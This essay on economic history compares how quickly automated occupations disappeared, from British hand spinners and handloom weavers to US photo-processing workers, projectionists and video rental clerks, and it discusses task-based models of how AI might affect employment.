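In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider use an average output of 2.5 pounds of wool or cotton a week for a hand spinner, where earlier historians assumed that a woman could spin about a pound a day. They drew on the account books of merchants, workhouses and charities, and found that only the very best spinners managed four pounds a week. Widow Watson, one of the steadiest workers in the records, delivered 63 pounds to an Essex merchant in 32 weeks. If each spinner produced less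 than historians had thought, Britain must have needed more of them. A calculation on this basis puts their number in the 1770s at between 1.18 and 1.38 million.

Benjamin Schneider's later *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* gives a lower estimate of about 700,000 people spinning around 1770, or 8 percent of the British population. FT Chinese's *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* (2026) quotes him describing this as "nearly one in six women and children", while his 2023 working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, put it at up to one in five. The highest estimate for the 1770s is about twice the lowest. Even 700,000 would probably have made spinning the largest employment outside farming.

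Hand spinning paid badly. Humphries and Schneider put spinners' average earnings in the 1770s at about 4.5 pence a day, which was 72 percent of what women earned in casual day work and 36 percent of what men earned. A modest living for one adult cost about 3.7 pence a day.

The economic historian Robert Allen put spinners' pay at 12 pence a day in the early 1770s and argued that high wages made spinning machines worth inventing. Humphries and Schneider found only one contemporary report that supported the 12 pence. In his reply, *Spinning their wheels*, Allen objects that nobody knows how many hours these women worked, so low daily earnings could hide a good hourly wage. He also says the output figures come mainly from schools and charities. The second objection has some merit, because the Essex merchant's spinners averaged 3.4 pounds a week, well above the 2.5 that Humphries and Schneider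 assume. But the merchant often paid only about 7 pence a pound, or about 4 pence a day. So the best commercial evidence also points to low daily earnings, however many hours the women worked.

### How the spinning work disappeared

Around 1764, James Hargreaves built the spinning jenny, which let one person turn many spindles by hand. In 1769, Richard Arkwright patented the water frame, which used rollers and a water wheel to make strong cotton thread. Samuel Crompton combined the two ideas in 1779 in his spinning mule.

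Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours by hand in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours on the first mules, 1,000 on the larger mules of about 1790, and 300 on the power-assisted mules of about 1795. The first figure must describe very fine yarn, because a British hand spinner making 2.5 pounds a week would have needed 40 weeks, or roughly 2,500 hours, to spin 100 pounds. The machines' early advantage on ordinary yarn may therefore have been much smaller than the 25 to 1 these figures imply, though Schneider estimates that output per worker rose more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. It's also hard to know which machines most mills used before official factory statistics began in the 1830s. For *After the great inventions* (2022), Maw, Solar and colleagues collected 1,465 newspaper advertisements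 for machinery to fill the gap.

Hand spinning disappeared first in cotton. William Radcliffe, who set up as a cotton manufacturer in the 1780s, had learned to spin on both the hand wheel and the jenny by the age of 24, so the two overlapped. *The Industrial Revolution*, an old economic history, quotes an account of a "complete change" between 1770 and 1788, by the end of which all but one establishment had discarded their hand wheels. The account may cover only one district of Lancashire. If nine-tenths of the hand spinning there disappeared in those 18 years, its half-life was about five and a half years.

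Elsewhere the change came later, because most spinners outside Lancashire worked with wool or flax, which were harder to spin by machine. The wheel stayed in general use for wool long after the jenny had succeeded in cotton, according to *The Industrial Revolution*. Local reports from the 1790s show how uneven the change was:

| Place | Year | What observers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Barnstaple and Ottery St Mary, Devon | 1791 | Jennies in use; spinners uneasy, but little effect on the trade |
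| Kendal, Westmorland | 1791 | Machines seemed to hurt hand spinning at first, then complaints stopped |
| Pucklechurch, Gloucestershire | 1790s | Less skilled spinners losing work; the rest spinning finer yarn for the same money |
| Huntingdonshire | 1793 | Constant work for women and children, but very poor pay |
| Cornwall | 1795 | Spinners clearly felt the competition from jennies |

Berkshire magistrates began topping up labourers' wages to make up for lost spinning income. *The Industrial Revolution* argues that these payments prevented protest and so made it easier for employers to bring in jennies, which were cheap and needed neither water nor steam power.

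Schneider tracked the change nationally by comparing accounts of women's work from around 1770, 1797 and 1834. In 1797 only a handful of places had little or seasonal work for women, although that survey covered fewer places than the others. By 1834, 34 percent of the 1,563 parishes that answered an official inquiry into poor relief had little or irregular work for women, and another 14 percent had none. Among the places that appear in both the first and last sets of accounts, more than 40 percent had women spinning around 1770, and none reported spinning in 1834. Most of the loss outside the cotton districts therefore came after the mid-1790s, thirty years or more after the jenny. A few hand spinners kept working. In 1815 the parish of Holton in Oxfordshire paid a spinner, recorded as Blind Headington, 6 pence a pound to spin the flax for two pairs of sheets.

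It is harder to establish what happened to the women. Textile factories employed less than 1 percent of the population in 1851, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Burnette, an economic historian, writes that lace-making and straw-plaiting replaced spinning in a few places and that elsewhere women remained unemployed. Some scholars have argued that women chose to leave paid work. Schneider's strongest evidence against this is that several parishes, unprompted, blamed the loss of spinning for women's lack of work. But there were no unemployment statistics, and the records for the matched places are more than sixty years apart, during which a growing population also competed for farm work. Schneider shows convincingly that spinning disappeared and that many women were short of work in the 1830s, but it remains uncertain how much of that shortage spinning machines caused.

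### More looms and more weavers

Machine spinning created the occupation of cotton handloom weaving. Hand-spun cotton was too weak for the warp, the lengthwise threads of a cloth, so weavers used linen for those until Arkwright's water frame made strong cotton thread. The historian Duncan Bythell writes in *The Handloom Weavers* (1969) that cotton hand weavers did not exist as a group before the 1770s. Cheap yarn then created a need for weavers, and many former spinners took up the work, which was easy to learn and needed little equipment.

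Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785. The estimates below cover only cotton. They come from Acemoglu and Johnson, who rely mostly on figures the statistician George Wood compiled in 1910 and on parliamentary inquiries.

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Handloom weavers' weekly pay (pence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | – | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | very few | 240 |
| 1813 | 212,000 | 2,400 | – |
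| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 99 |
| 1830 | 240,000 | – | 75 |
| 1833–34 | 200,000–250,000 | 100,000 | – |

These numbers are rough. Bythell warned about the quality of the early data but thought that 200,000 to 250,000 would not overstate the peak number of handloom weavers, and another historian adds perhaps 50,000 helpers. Power looms are no better documented. Richard Guest, writing in 1823, counted 2,000 in the Manchester area in 1818 and 5,732 in 1821. He put the total for Great Britain in 1823 at "not less than" 10,000, which is below the usual figure for 1820. The number of weavers peaked at different times in different places. In east Lancashire the peak came in the mid-1820s, when about 60,000 people, or 40 percent of the population, were handloom weavers, according to the Open University's *'Alas Poor Weavers'*.

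The last years of handloom weaving are the least well measured. Bythell writes that by the late 1840s the cotton hand weavers "had effectively vanished". If this means that nine-tenths of the 240,000 weavers of 1831 had gone by 1848, their number halved about every five years, faster than the number of elevator operators fell in the 1960s. Wood's pay series runs to 1862, so some weavers probably remained after the 1840s.

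### Why the number of weavers kept growing

The early power loom was a poor substitute for the handloom. Workers had to coat the warp with paste to keep it from breaking, and at first they did this by hand on the loom, which meant stopping the machine repeatedly. Once a separate machine prepared the warp, the loom could run without these stops and one worker could mind two looms. The historian David Landes, cited by Acemoglu and Johnson, judged that power looms were hardly faster than handlooms in the first decade of the nineteenth century. By the mid-1820s a power loom was up to seven and a half times as fast, and a boy with two of them could do up to fifteen times the work of a cottage weaver. The power loom thus took about forty years from Cartwright's patent to mature.

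Demand for cloth was also growing fast. Britain imported about 26 million pounds of raw cotton a year in the early 1790s and 300 million in the early 1830s. By Landes's highest estimate of their speed, the 100,000 power looms of 1833 could do the work of 750,000 handlooms, three times as many as Britain had. Mills could therefore take over most of the market without yet reducing the number of hand weavers, much as American telephone companies added both dial exchanges and operators in the 1920s.

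Another reason mill owners kept hand weavers on was that an idle handloom, unlike an idle power loom, cost them nothing. According to the local history site Cottontown, manufacturers who installed power looms still gave work to handloom weavers but laid them off first when trade was bad.

### Falling pay and a trade that would not die

The weavers' pay fell much earlier than their numbers. In the late 1790s a good weaver could earn 40 shillings (480 pence) for a four-day week. Wood's average had fallen to 240 pence by 1806, 99 by 1820 and 75 by 1830. A week's earnings bought about 281 pounds of food in 1797–1804, averaged across flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat, and 103 pounds in 1818–25. Weavers responded by working longer, up to 14 or 16 hours a day by the 1830s, which put more cloth on the market and probably pushed rates down further.

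A simple comparison shows how low pay can protect an obsolete trade. A manufacturer will switch to power looms only if

machine cost per piece + factory wages per piece < hand weaver's rate per piece

Falling pay for hand weavers could delay the switch to power looms. Suppose a power loom costs a mill 30 pence per piece of cloth, 20 for machinery and fuel and 10 for wages (invented figures). If hand weavers charge 50 pence, the mill saves 20 pence a piece by switching. If their rate falls to 28 pence, hand weaving is cheaper, even though the loom is faster, and the loom is not worth buying until it improves further. *The Industrial Revolution*, citing parliamentary reports of 1840, describes this happening with some goods, for which wages were so low that machinery did not pay.

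Pay also affected invention. Allen (2018), in *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom*, argues that weavers' high earnings in the 1790s made it profitable to develop power looms, because each one saved expensive labour. Manufacturers could therefore use cruder looms than they would otherwise have accepted. The looms then destroyed the value of the weavers' skill, and the fall in pay that followed presumably slowed the spread of the looms.

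Power looms can't explain the early fall in handloom weavers' pay. In 1813 there was only about one power loom for every 90 handloom weavers, and pay had already been falling for more than ten years. The ease of entering the trade and the end of the boom that had drawn so many people into it probably mattered more. Some contemporaries blamed exports of machine-spun yarn, which supplied lower-paid weavers on the Continent. Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on the power loom, and there is good evidence for this from about 1820 on.

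Low pay also explains less about why hand weaving survived in the 1830s than in the 1810s. In 1820 a hand weaver earned about four-fifths of a cotton factory worker's wage, and many power looms were still not much faster than a handloom, so hand weaving could compete on price. A few years later, a boy with two good looms could do fifteen times the work of a hand weaver. To match him on labour cost alone, a hand weaver would have had to accept about a fifteenth of the boy's wage, which was too little to live on. Hand weavers were left mostly with work that the power loom did badly or that mills sent out when they were busy.

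Historians disagree about why so many weavers stayed at their handlooms. Landes stressed their "obstinacy and tenacity" in refusing factory discipline, and E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, described the independence and family life they would lose. Bythell, like Acemoglu and Johnson, points to the lack of other jobs. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, compared with 240,000 at handlooms, and preferred to hire women and children rather than men. The lack of other jobs is therefore the better explanation before the mid-1820s. Reluctance to enter the factories may have mattered more afterwards, when they were hiring in large numbers.

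The number of weavers is a poor measure of the trade's health in these years. It grew by 30 percent between 1806 and 1830, while weavers' total earnings fell by 59 percent, from about £184,000 a week to £75,000. These totals are Wood's counts of weavers multiplied by his figures for average pay.

### Why spinning went faster

Hand spinners' pay fell too, but this did not save their jobs. In Humphries and Schneider's figures, a day's spinning paid for 1.2 days of modest living for one adult in the 1770s and about half a day in the 1810s, though the later figure rests on only eight observations. Once a mill worker could spin a hundred times as much as a hand spinner, the hand spinner would have had to work for a hundredth of the mill wage to compete. Handloom weavers could stay in business by accepting lower pay because, for decades, the power loom was no faster than they were.

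Hand spinning of cotton and handloom weaving disappeared at more similar speeds if we count from when each machine worked well. Cotton's hand wheels had largely gone about twenty years after the water frame, which worked well almost from the start. Handloom weavers had largely gone about 25 years after the power loom became clearly better, in the mid-1820s. Handloom weaving survived so long mostly because a good machine took so long to arrive. Wool and flax spinners also had more time, since each fibre needed its own machinery, and hand spinning as a whole took more than fifty years to disappear.

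## What were the fastest disappearances?

Hand spinners and handloom weavers of cotton had largely disappeared within about 25 years of mills getting a good machine for their work. The occupations people now name as the fastest to vanish are newspaper compositors after computer typesetting, photo-processing workers after digital cameras, and film projectionists after digital projection. Video rental clerks are another example, although they lost their jobs because customers switched to a different product, not because a machine took over their work.

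Over their whole decline, none of these occupations shrank much faster than cotton spinning. They took about ten years to lose half their workers. But some had a stretch of several years in which employment halved every two to four years.

The table shows how employment fell. The counts of workers come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2004* and other editions of the same employer survey, except for the 1999 and 2018 photo-processing figures, which come from a 2022 review by the bureau. The two industry columns include everyone who worked in those businesses, whatever their job.

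| Year | Photofinishing industry | Photo-processing workers | Projectionists | Video rental industry (1999 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 71,600 | 76,440 | – | 100 |
| 2002 | 54,900 | 79,650 | 9,600 | 93 |
| 2004 | 42,800 | 84,960 | 10,290 | 89 |
| 2007 | 25,100 | 71,780 | – | 69 |
| 2011 | 14,000 | 50,570 | 8,890 | 23 |
| 2016 | 10,200 | – | about 5,200 | 7 |
| 2018 | 9,200 | 16,680 | – | 6 |
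| 2020 | 6,900 | – | 2,270 | 3 |
| 2023 | 7,000 | 5,770 | 2,610 | 2 |

### Photo-processing workers

Digital cameras began to outsell film cameras in the United States around 2003, which is a reasonable date for when the technology matured. How quickly employment then collapsed depends on which workers are counted.

The photofinishing industry, made up of businesses that mainly develop and print photographs, employed 82,100 people at its peak in 1988, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Other Services (Except Public Administration)* (2025). Employment drifted down to 71,000 by 2000, then fell to 31,900 in 2005 and 14,600 in 2010, a half-life of a little over four years. After 2010 the decline slowed to a half-life of more than twelve years, and the industry still employed 6,700 people in 2024.

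Between 1999 and 2004 the photo-processing industry lost 40 percent of its jobs, yet the number of photo-processing workers rose by 11 percent. Many of them worked outside the industry. In May 2011 the Bureau of Labor Statistics found 28,590 of the remaining 50,570 in general merchandise stores, department stores and drugstores. Digital cameras had made film unnecessary, but many people still wanted prints, which a shop could make from a memory card.

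The second loss came when people stopped printing their pictures, presumably because they could look at them on a phone. The occupation's half-life fell from about nine years between 2004 and 2011 to a little over four between 2011 and 2018, and a little over three between 2018 and 2023. By 2023, big retailers had mostly given up the work. None of the three kinds of store that dominated in 2011 was among the five largest employers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*.

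Interpolation between the counts suggests that the occupation had lost half its peak employment by about 2012 and nine-tenths by about 2021, nine and eighteen years after digital cameras matured. Official forecasters foresaw the trend but underestimated the decline. *Photographic Process Workers and Processing Machine Operators*, the government's 2004 outlook for the occupation, predicted "little or no employment growth" as digital photography spread. Employment was then at its peak, and it had fallen 93 percent by 2023.

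### Film projectionists

A projectionist threaded film through the projector and watched over the picture. A digital projector plays a file on a schedule, so one manager can run every screen in the building.

The big Hollywood studios agreed on a technical standard for digital cinema in 2005, and the equipment was mature at about that time. Cinemas held back at first because they would have to buy the projectors while the studios saved the cost of making and shipping film prints. To persuade them, the studios paid cinemas a fee when they showed a digital copy. Most American screens changed over between about 2009 and 2013, as the studios prepared to stop supplying film, which would soon have left any cinema that refused with few new films to show.

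The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, November 2003* lists 10,610 projectionists, the highest count in the recent series, though there were probably more in the middle of the twentieth century. The margin of error is wide because the occupation is so small. The bureau still counted 8,890 in May 2011, six years after the studios' agreement. By May 2016 only about half the 2003 number remained, with 4,890 in the film industries and a few hundred elsewhere.

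Data USA's *Motion picture projectionists*, which uses a different survey, shows a steeper drop, from 7,401 in 2014 to 3,235 in 2017. That is a fall of 56.3 percent over three years, or about 24 percent a year, though the page mislabels the 56.3 percent as the yearly average. Survey estimates for such a small occupation are also erratic.

The pandemic makes the later figures harder to interpret. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2,270 projectionists in May 2020, when most cinemas had closed, and 2,610 three years later. Cinemas have still not regained all of the 123,000 jobs they lost, according to the bureau's *Picture this* (2026), so digital projection is not the only reason there are fewer projectionists. In 2023 the number of projectionists was about 75 percent below its 2003 level. At its average rate of decline since 2011, which halves the number in just under seven years, it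 would reach 90 percent below that level in about 2032.

### Newspaper compositors

Compositors set type for printing. For most of the twentieth century, newspaper compositors worked largely on the Linotype, a keyboard machine that cast each line of text in hot metal. By the early 1970s computers could drive photographic typesetters well enough for a daily paper. *The New York Times* set its last pages in hot metal in July 1978.

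The printers' jobs disappeared more slowly than their machines. In 1974 the New York printers' union agreed to let the *Times* and the *Daily News* automate their composing rooms, and in return the papers guaranteed the jobs of their regular printers. The *Times* could therefore scrap its Linotypes in one night and still employ many of the men who had run them. Their numbers then fell through attrition.

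There is no reliable half-life for newspaper Linotype operators. The census combined them with hand compositors and with typesetters in book and commercial printing, and the comparable yearly surveys start in 1999, two decades after the *Times* gave up Linotype. Prepress technicians, who prepare pages for the press, are the closest surviving occupation. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics review, their number fell from 109,350 in 1999 to 29,990 in 2018, a half-life of ten years. By the time of these counts, desktop publishing had also affected the trade.

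### Video rental clerks

The video rental industry had the steepest fall. Multiplying together the yearly percentage changes in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Real Estate and Rental and Leasing* (2026) shows that employment peaked in 1999, and that half the jobs were gone by 2009, 90 percent by 2014 and 98.9 percent by 2025. Between 2008 and 2014, the number of jobs halved about every two and a quarter years.

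The video rental industry had already lost 31 percent of its jobs when Netflix started streaming in 2007, so streaming can't explain how the decline began. DVDs by post, rental kiosks and cheap discs probably account for much of that early loss. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Video Rental Is America's Most Quickly Dying Industry* (2016) attributes the decline mostly to streaming and on-demand viewing, and FRED Blog's *Another industry disrupted by the Internet* also credits streaming. The worst year was 2011, when employment fell by 39 percent. Blockbuster, the largest chain, had filed for bankruptcy in September 2010.

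Video rental was an industry, though, and statisticians never classified its clerks as a separate occupation. They grouped them with people who rent out cars and tools, as counter and rental clerks. That occupation grew from 392,600 people in 1999 to 417,000 in 2009, while half of the video rental jobs disappeared. A search for vanished occupations would therefore miss video rental, the fastest collapse of the four.

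### What made them fast

All of these workforces were small. Prepress technicians, the largest of the three occupations with recent counts, made up less than a tenth of one percent of American jobs in 1999. The 2022 review found the same pattern across 669 occupations between 1999 and 2018. Only 21 shrank by half or more per decade, and they held 1 percent of all jobs. Occupations that shrank this fast accounted for 4 percent of jobs in occupations with fewer than 50,000 workers, but 0.3 percent in those with more than 250,000. A large occupation usually contains many different jobs in many kinds of workplace, and a single machine rarely suits them all.

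Few people had to agree to the change in cinemas and newspapers. A handful of studios could set the pace for every cinema in the country, and a newspaper publisher could convert a whole composing room once the union had settled. In photography and video rental, millions of customers each made their own choice, but many jobs still disappeared at once when a chain closed its photo counters or Blockbuster failed.

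Photo labs and video rental had the shortest half-lives mainly because their customers could switch without waiting for the old employers to change. AT&T could not replace its operators until it had re-equipped its exchanges and its customers, but photo labs lost their business when customers bought cameras that needed no film. The labs' reluctance or shortage of money could not delay that.

Where people adopted the new technology, it also replaced nearly all of the occupation's work. Someone who streams a film needs nothing from a rental clerk, whereas telephone operators still handled long-distance calls and directory enquiries after their exchange switched to dial. Photo processing partly supports this, because the occupation held up for as long as people wanted prints.

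These workers also could not hold on by accepting lower pay, as handloom weavers did, because no wage cut would have brought back customers who had no film to develop. Projectionists' average hourly pay rose from $9.79 in November 2003 to $21.06 in 2023, much faster than prices, presumably because the ordinary multiplex jobs had gone, leaving a smaller group of specialists.

### Is ten years the typical half-life?

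In *What Happened To The So-Called AI Job Apocalypse?*, an August 2026 article for RealClearMarkets, Joe Bertolami estimated that the median half-life in the largest technological disruptions of recent decades was about ten years. Bertolami put fast cases such as photo processing at one to five years and typical ones at eight to thirteen, but did not list the disruptions behind the median or show how he dated them. He is a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Clifton AI, which sells AI tools for investment research.

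Some of the figures hold up. The 98.9 percent fall in video rental jobs matches the Bureau's series exactly. The article's 83 percent fall for word processing is close to the 2022 review's figure for word processors and typists, an 80 percent fall between 1999 and 2018, which implies a half-life of eight years.

The figure for photo processing is shakier. Bertolami counts the half-life from peak employment, which gives 17 years for the photofinishing industry, from 1988 to 2005, and about eight for the occupation. The industry's half-life is five years only if the count starts in 2000, when its steep fall began, so "one to five years" describes the worst part of the decline.

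The review lists the 30 occupations that lost the most jobs between 1999 and 2018, which allows a rough check on the median. The median half-life for these occupations is about thirteen and a half years. Telephone operators declined fastest, with a half-life of just under six years, and only seven of the 30 had a half-life of ten years or less. But foreign competition and offshoring contributed to many of these losses, for example among sewing machine operators and computer programmers. A narrower group of eight includes only occupations whose work was plainly taken over by computers or digital devices: word processors, computer operators, data entry keyers, file clerks, telephone operators, switchboard operators, prepress technicians and photo-processing workers. Their median half-life is a little over nine years. Someone else might choose a slightly different eight, but about ten years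 is a plausible figure for occupations that a technology has clearly displaced.

A ten-year half-life is a poor guide to occupations that a technology only threatens. Only 3 percent of the 669 occupations in the review shrank that quickly, so a forecaster who treats ten years as normal is assuming that the occupation will be one of them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower declines over the next decade. The steepest in its *Fastest declining occupations* is 34 percent by 2035, for word processors and typists, which is a half-life of about 16 years.

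The article also miscalculates job creation, though correcting the error strengthens its optimistic argument. It divides payroll growth of 25.7 million by nearly 20 million lost jobs and concludes that the economy created 1.3 new jobs for each one destroyed. But payroll growth already subtracts the losses, so employers must have created about 46 million jobs, or 2.3 for each one lost.

### The cases on the same clocks

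The table below shows how long each decline took, measured from when the substitute matured and from when employment peaked. Many of the dates are interpolated between counts several years apart, and the maturity dates are judgements. The row for telephone operators includes switchboard operators, and the two groups together numbered about 299,000 in 1999 and 77,000 in 2018.

| Case | Substitute mature | Peak | Half gone | 90 percent gone | Years from maturity (half / 90 percent) | Years from peak (half / 90 percent) |
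|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton hand spinners, Lancashire | 1769 | about 1770 | about 1776 | about 1788 | 7 / 19 | 6 / 18 |
| Hand spinners, all fibres, Britain | varied by fibre | about 1770 | after 1795 | by 1834 | – | over 25 / under 65 |
| Cotton handloom weavers, Britain | about 1825 | about 1830 | about 1838 | about 1848 | 13 / 23 | 8 / 18 |
| Telephone operators, US | about 1919 | 1970 | about 2004 | about 2024 | 85 / 105 | 34 / 54 |
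| Elevator operators, US | 1950 | 1950 | about 1966 | about 1988 | 16 / 38 | 16 / 38 |
| Newspaper compositors, US | early 1970s | not known | not known | not known | – | – |
| Prepress technicians, US | no clear date | 1999 (first count) | about 2009 | not by 2018 | – | 10 / – |
| Photo-processing workers, US | about 2003 | 2004 | about 2012 | about 2021 | 9 / 18 | 8 / 17 |
| Projectionists, US | about 2005 | 2003 | about 2016 | not by 2023 | 11 / – | 13 / – |
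| Video rental industry, US | about 2007 | 1999 | 2009 | 2014 | 2 / 7 | 10 / 15 |

The median time from peak to half is ten years, the same as Bertolami's, although people remember most of these occupations because they vanished. Video rental's two years from maturity is misleading, since the industry was shrinking well before streaming arrived. Apart from video rental, no occupation here lost half its workers in less than about seven years after its substitute matured, or nine-tenths in less than about eighteen.

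## Can AI do every task in a job, and why does that matter?

Digital cameras and streaming left the staff of photo labs and video shops almost nothing to do, but dial exchanges left telephone operators several of their tasks. How fast AI could end an occupation therefore depends on whether it can do all of the tasks or only most of them. The difference is large because an occupation can grow while machines do nine-tenths of its work.

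### Nine tasks out of ten

Suppose an occupation consists of ten tasks that take equal time, and machines take over nine of them at no cost. Each worker can then spend the whole day on the tenth task and produce ten times as much. If competition makes firms pass the saving on to customers, the price falls to a tenth of what it was.

Employment then depends on how much more people buy. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, written η. When the price falls to a tenth, the quantity sold rises by a factor of 10^η. Each unit needs a tenth of the labour it needed before, so

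employment after ÷ employment before = 10^η × 1/10 = 10^(η − 1)

The table shows the results for three values of η. In the fourth column, machines have also taken over nine-tenths of the last task, so they do 99 percent of the work.

| η | Quantity sold, nine tasks automated | Employment, nine tasks automated | Employment, 99 percent automated | Employment, all ten automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
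| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times | 0.1 times | 0 |
| 1 | 10 times | unchanged | unchanged | 0 |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times | 10 times | 0 |

If η is 1.5, the occupation employs ten times as many workers as it did originally when machines do 99 percent of the work, and none once machines also do the last 1 percent. Growing employment is therefore weak evidence that an occupation is safe. The number of elevator operators more than doubled while engineers automated most of the driving.

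The calculation assumes that machines are free, wages stay the same, η does not change as the price falls, and nobody outside the occupation takes over the tenth task. It also assumes that the workers' pay makes up the whole price, which is rarely true. When pay is a small part of the price, automating the work lowers the price only a little, so it does little to save the occupation. If pay is a fifth of the price, for example, automating nine-tenths of the work makes the product 18 percent cheaper. With η at 1.5, sales then rise by about 35 percent, and employment falls to about 13 percent of its old level. To keep everyone employed, η would have to be nearly 12.

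### Why demand runs out

Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, used changes in demand to explain why employment in some American industries rose for decades under rapid automation and then collapsed. People will pay a great deal for their first set of clothes, but they buy cloth for curtains only when it is cheap. While cloth is expensive, a price cut therefore opens up many new uses. Once it is cheap, people already have most of the cloth they want, so a further cut increases sales only slightly.

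Bessen's rough estimates of η fell steeply in all three industries:

| Product | Early estimate | Late estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. Between 1958 and 2011, production jobs in one large branch of the textile industry fell from over 300,000 to 16,000, halving about every 12 years on average. Imports caused some of the loss.

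One of the demand curves Bessen considers shows the turning point clearly. If the quantity sold is proportional to e^(−λp), where p is the price and λ is a constant, then the elasticity of demand, η, equals λp and falls in proportion to the price. Suppose η starts at 5 and better technology cuts the price tenfold. Sales rise about ninetyfold and employment ninefold. A second tenfold cut raises sales by only 57 percent, and employment falls by 84 percent.

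Bessen concludes that faster progress in AI would create jobs faster, as long as demand is elastic (η above 1) and people still do part of the work. He limits the argument to the next ten or twenty years, because markets may become saturated and AI may learn to replace people completely. His three manufacturing industries are also weak evidence about legal advice or accounting, and nobody knows how much more of either people would buy at a tenth of the price.

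### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bank tellers are the standard example of an occupation that survived automation. A table published by the National Academies shows that the number of cash machines in the United States rose from 13,800 in 1979 to 109,080 in 1994, while the number of bank employees of all kinds rose from 1.40 to 1.49 million. There were about 500,000 tellers in 1980 and about 550,000 in 2010.

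Cash machines took over much of the tellers' routine work, so each branch needed fewer tellers. That made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more. The remaining tellers spent more time selling accounts and helping customers with problems. The tellers' case resembles the calculation above, with the number of branches as the quantity that grew. Lower running costs were probably not the only reason for that growth, since states and Congress were also lifting limits on where banks could open branches.

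The occupation later shrank, even though anyone writing its history in 2010 would have concluded that automation was good for tellers. By 2023 the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only about 350,000 tellers, a half-life of about twenty years at the rate of decline since 2010. Cash machines had been common for decades, so they can't explain the timing. Online and mobile banking probably explain more of it, because they gave customers less reason to visit a branch. Cash machines took over one of the teller's tasks, whereas phones that could pay bills and deposit cheques reduced the need for everything else the teller did.

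### Two centuries of patents and tasks

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, tested whether occupations have generally fared better under partial automation than under broad automation. They used a language model's descriptions of the tasks in each census occupation, about fourteen per occupation in each decade. They then had another model summarise about twelve million American patents issued since 1836.

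To match patents to tasks, they converted every summary and every task into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A task counted as exposed to a patent if the match was among the closest 5 percent. The task's exposure in a given period is the share of that period's patents that pass this test. For each occupation they calculated

average exposure = the mean exposure of its tasks

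concentration = the mean squared difference between each task's exposure and that average

Suppose two occupations have ten tasks each. In the first, every task has an exposure of 0.05. In the second, one task has an exposure of 0.5 and the rest have none. Average exposure is 0.05 in both, but concentration is zero in the first and 0.0225 in the second. If people can shift their time to unexposed tasks, the second occupation should do better.

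Most of the reported matches look sensible. Patents for automatic telephone exchanges matched telephone operators, and a refrigerator patent matched ice dealers. But the method also matched a cotton-picking spindle to textile weavers, when the cotton picker replaced field workers.

The main results are differences in employment growth, in percentage points, between occupations one standard deviation apart. Standard deviation is a common measure of how widely values spread around their average.

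| Difference between occupations | Over ten years | Over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Average exposure one standard deviation higher | 11 to 13 lower | 21 to 24 lower |
| Concentration one standard deviation higher | 6 to 7 higher | 8 to 13 higher |

The effects grew for about five decades after the patents and then levelled off. Inventors might have aimed their work at occupations that were already changing, which would distort the comparison, so Liu and colleagues also predicted each field's patents from earlier breakthroughs in other fields. The results were much the same.

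These average effects are large, but they explain little of what happened to any one occupation. Growth rates had a standard deviation of about 75 percent per decade, and the two measures and the controls together explained less than 5 percent of that variation over ten years. By these estimates, an occupation two standard deviations above average in exposure would lose about 24 points per decade relative to a typical one. If the typical occupation stayed the same size, the exposed one would take nearly thirty years to shrink by half. The occupations people remember as vanished shrank much faster, which suggests that they were unusual even among heavily exposed occupations.

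The finding about concentration is less secure. When Liu and colleagues controlled for how much manual and cognitive work each occupation initially involved, the effect of average exposure shrank but remained, while the estimated effect of concentration fell sharply and became imprecise. They concluded that the concentration effect partly reflects differences between broad kinds of work. Occupations with concentrated exposure may have grown because they involved less manual labour, which was declining anyway.

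The protective effect also seems to have weakened over time. One standard deviation more concentration went with about 12 points more growth over a decade in 1910–1970, but only about 4 in 1960–2020. Among occupations in the same broad sector, the estimate for the later period was 1.4 points and could not be distinguished from zero. The later period is probably the better guide to AI because it includes computers.

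The economist Christina Patterson raised a different problem in a comment published with the study. The language model tends to list ten to fifteen tasks for any occupation, however simple. When Patterson asked one for the tasks of a telephone operator in the 1920s, it listed twelve, including plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers. Most were parts of one task, connecting calls. An automatic exchange would therefore appear to affect many tasks, although it eliminated one central task. Conversely, concentrated exposure might usually mean that a technology affected only minor work. Growth in such occupations would then show that their main work was spared, not that workers had moved to other tasks.

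Lawrence Schmidt, a coauthor of the study, replied that the lists may weight tasks implicitly, because important work takes up more lines. He and his coauthors also reported similar results in other research that used official task weights. Patterson's reading still seems at least as plausible as theirs for the older cases, since elevator operators had other tasks too and still lost their jobs.

Liu and colleagues also simulated the effects of AI over the next decade. They assumed that AI can do cognitive tasks that need less than a year of preparation, can half do those that need one to five years, and can't do the rest. That left about a third of all tasks exposed. In the simulation, demand for clerks and technicians falls by 0.85 percent a year relative to demand for production, transport and construction workers. At that rate, relative demand would halve in about eighty years. The decline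 is slow largely because of the assumption about which tasks AI can do, and AI has been improving quickly at tasks that take people years to learn.

### How much of a job can AI do now?

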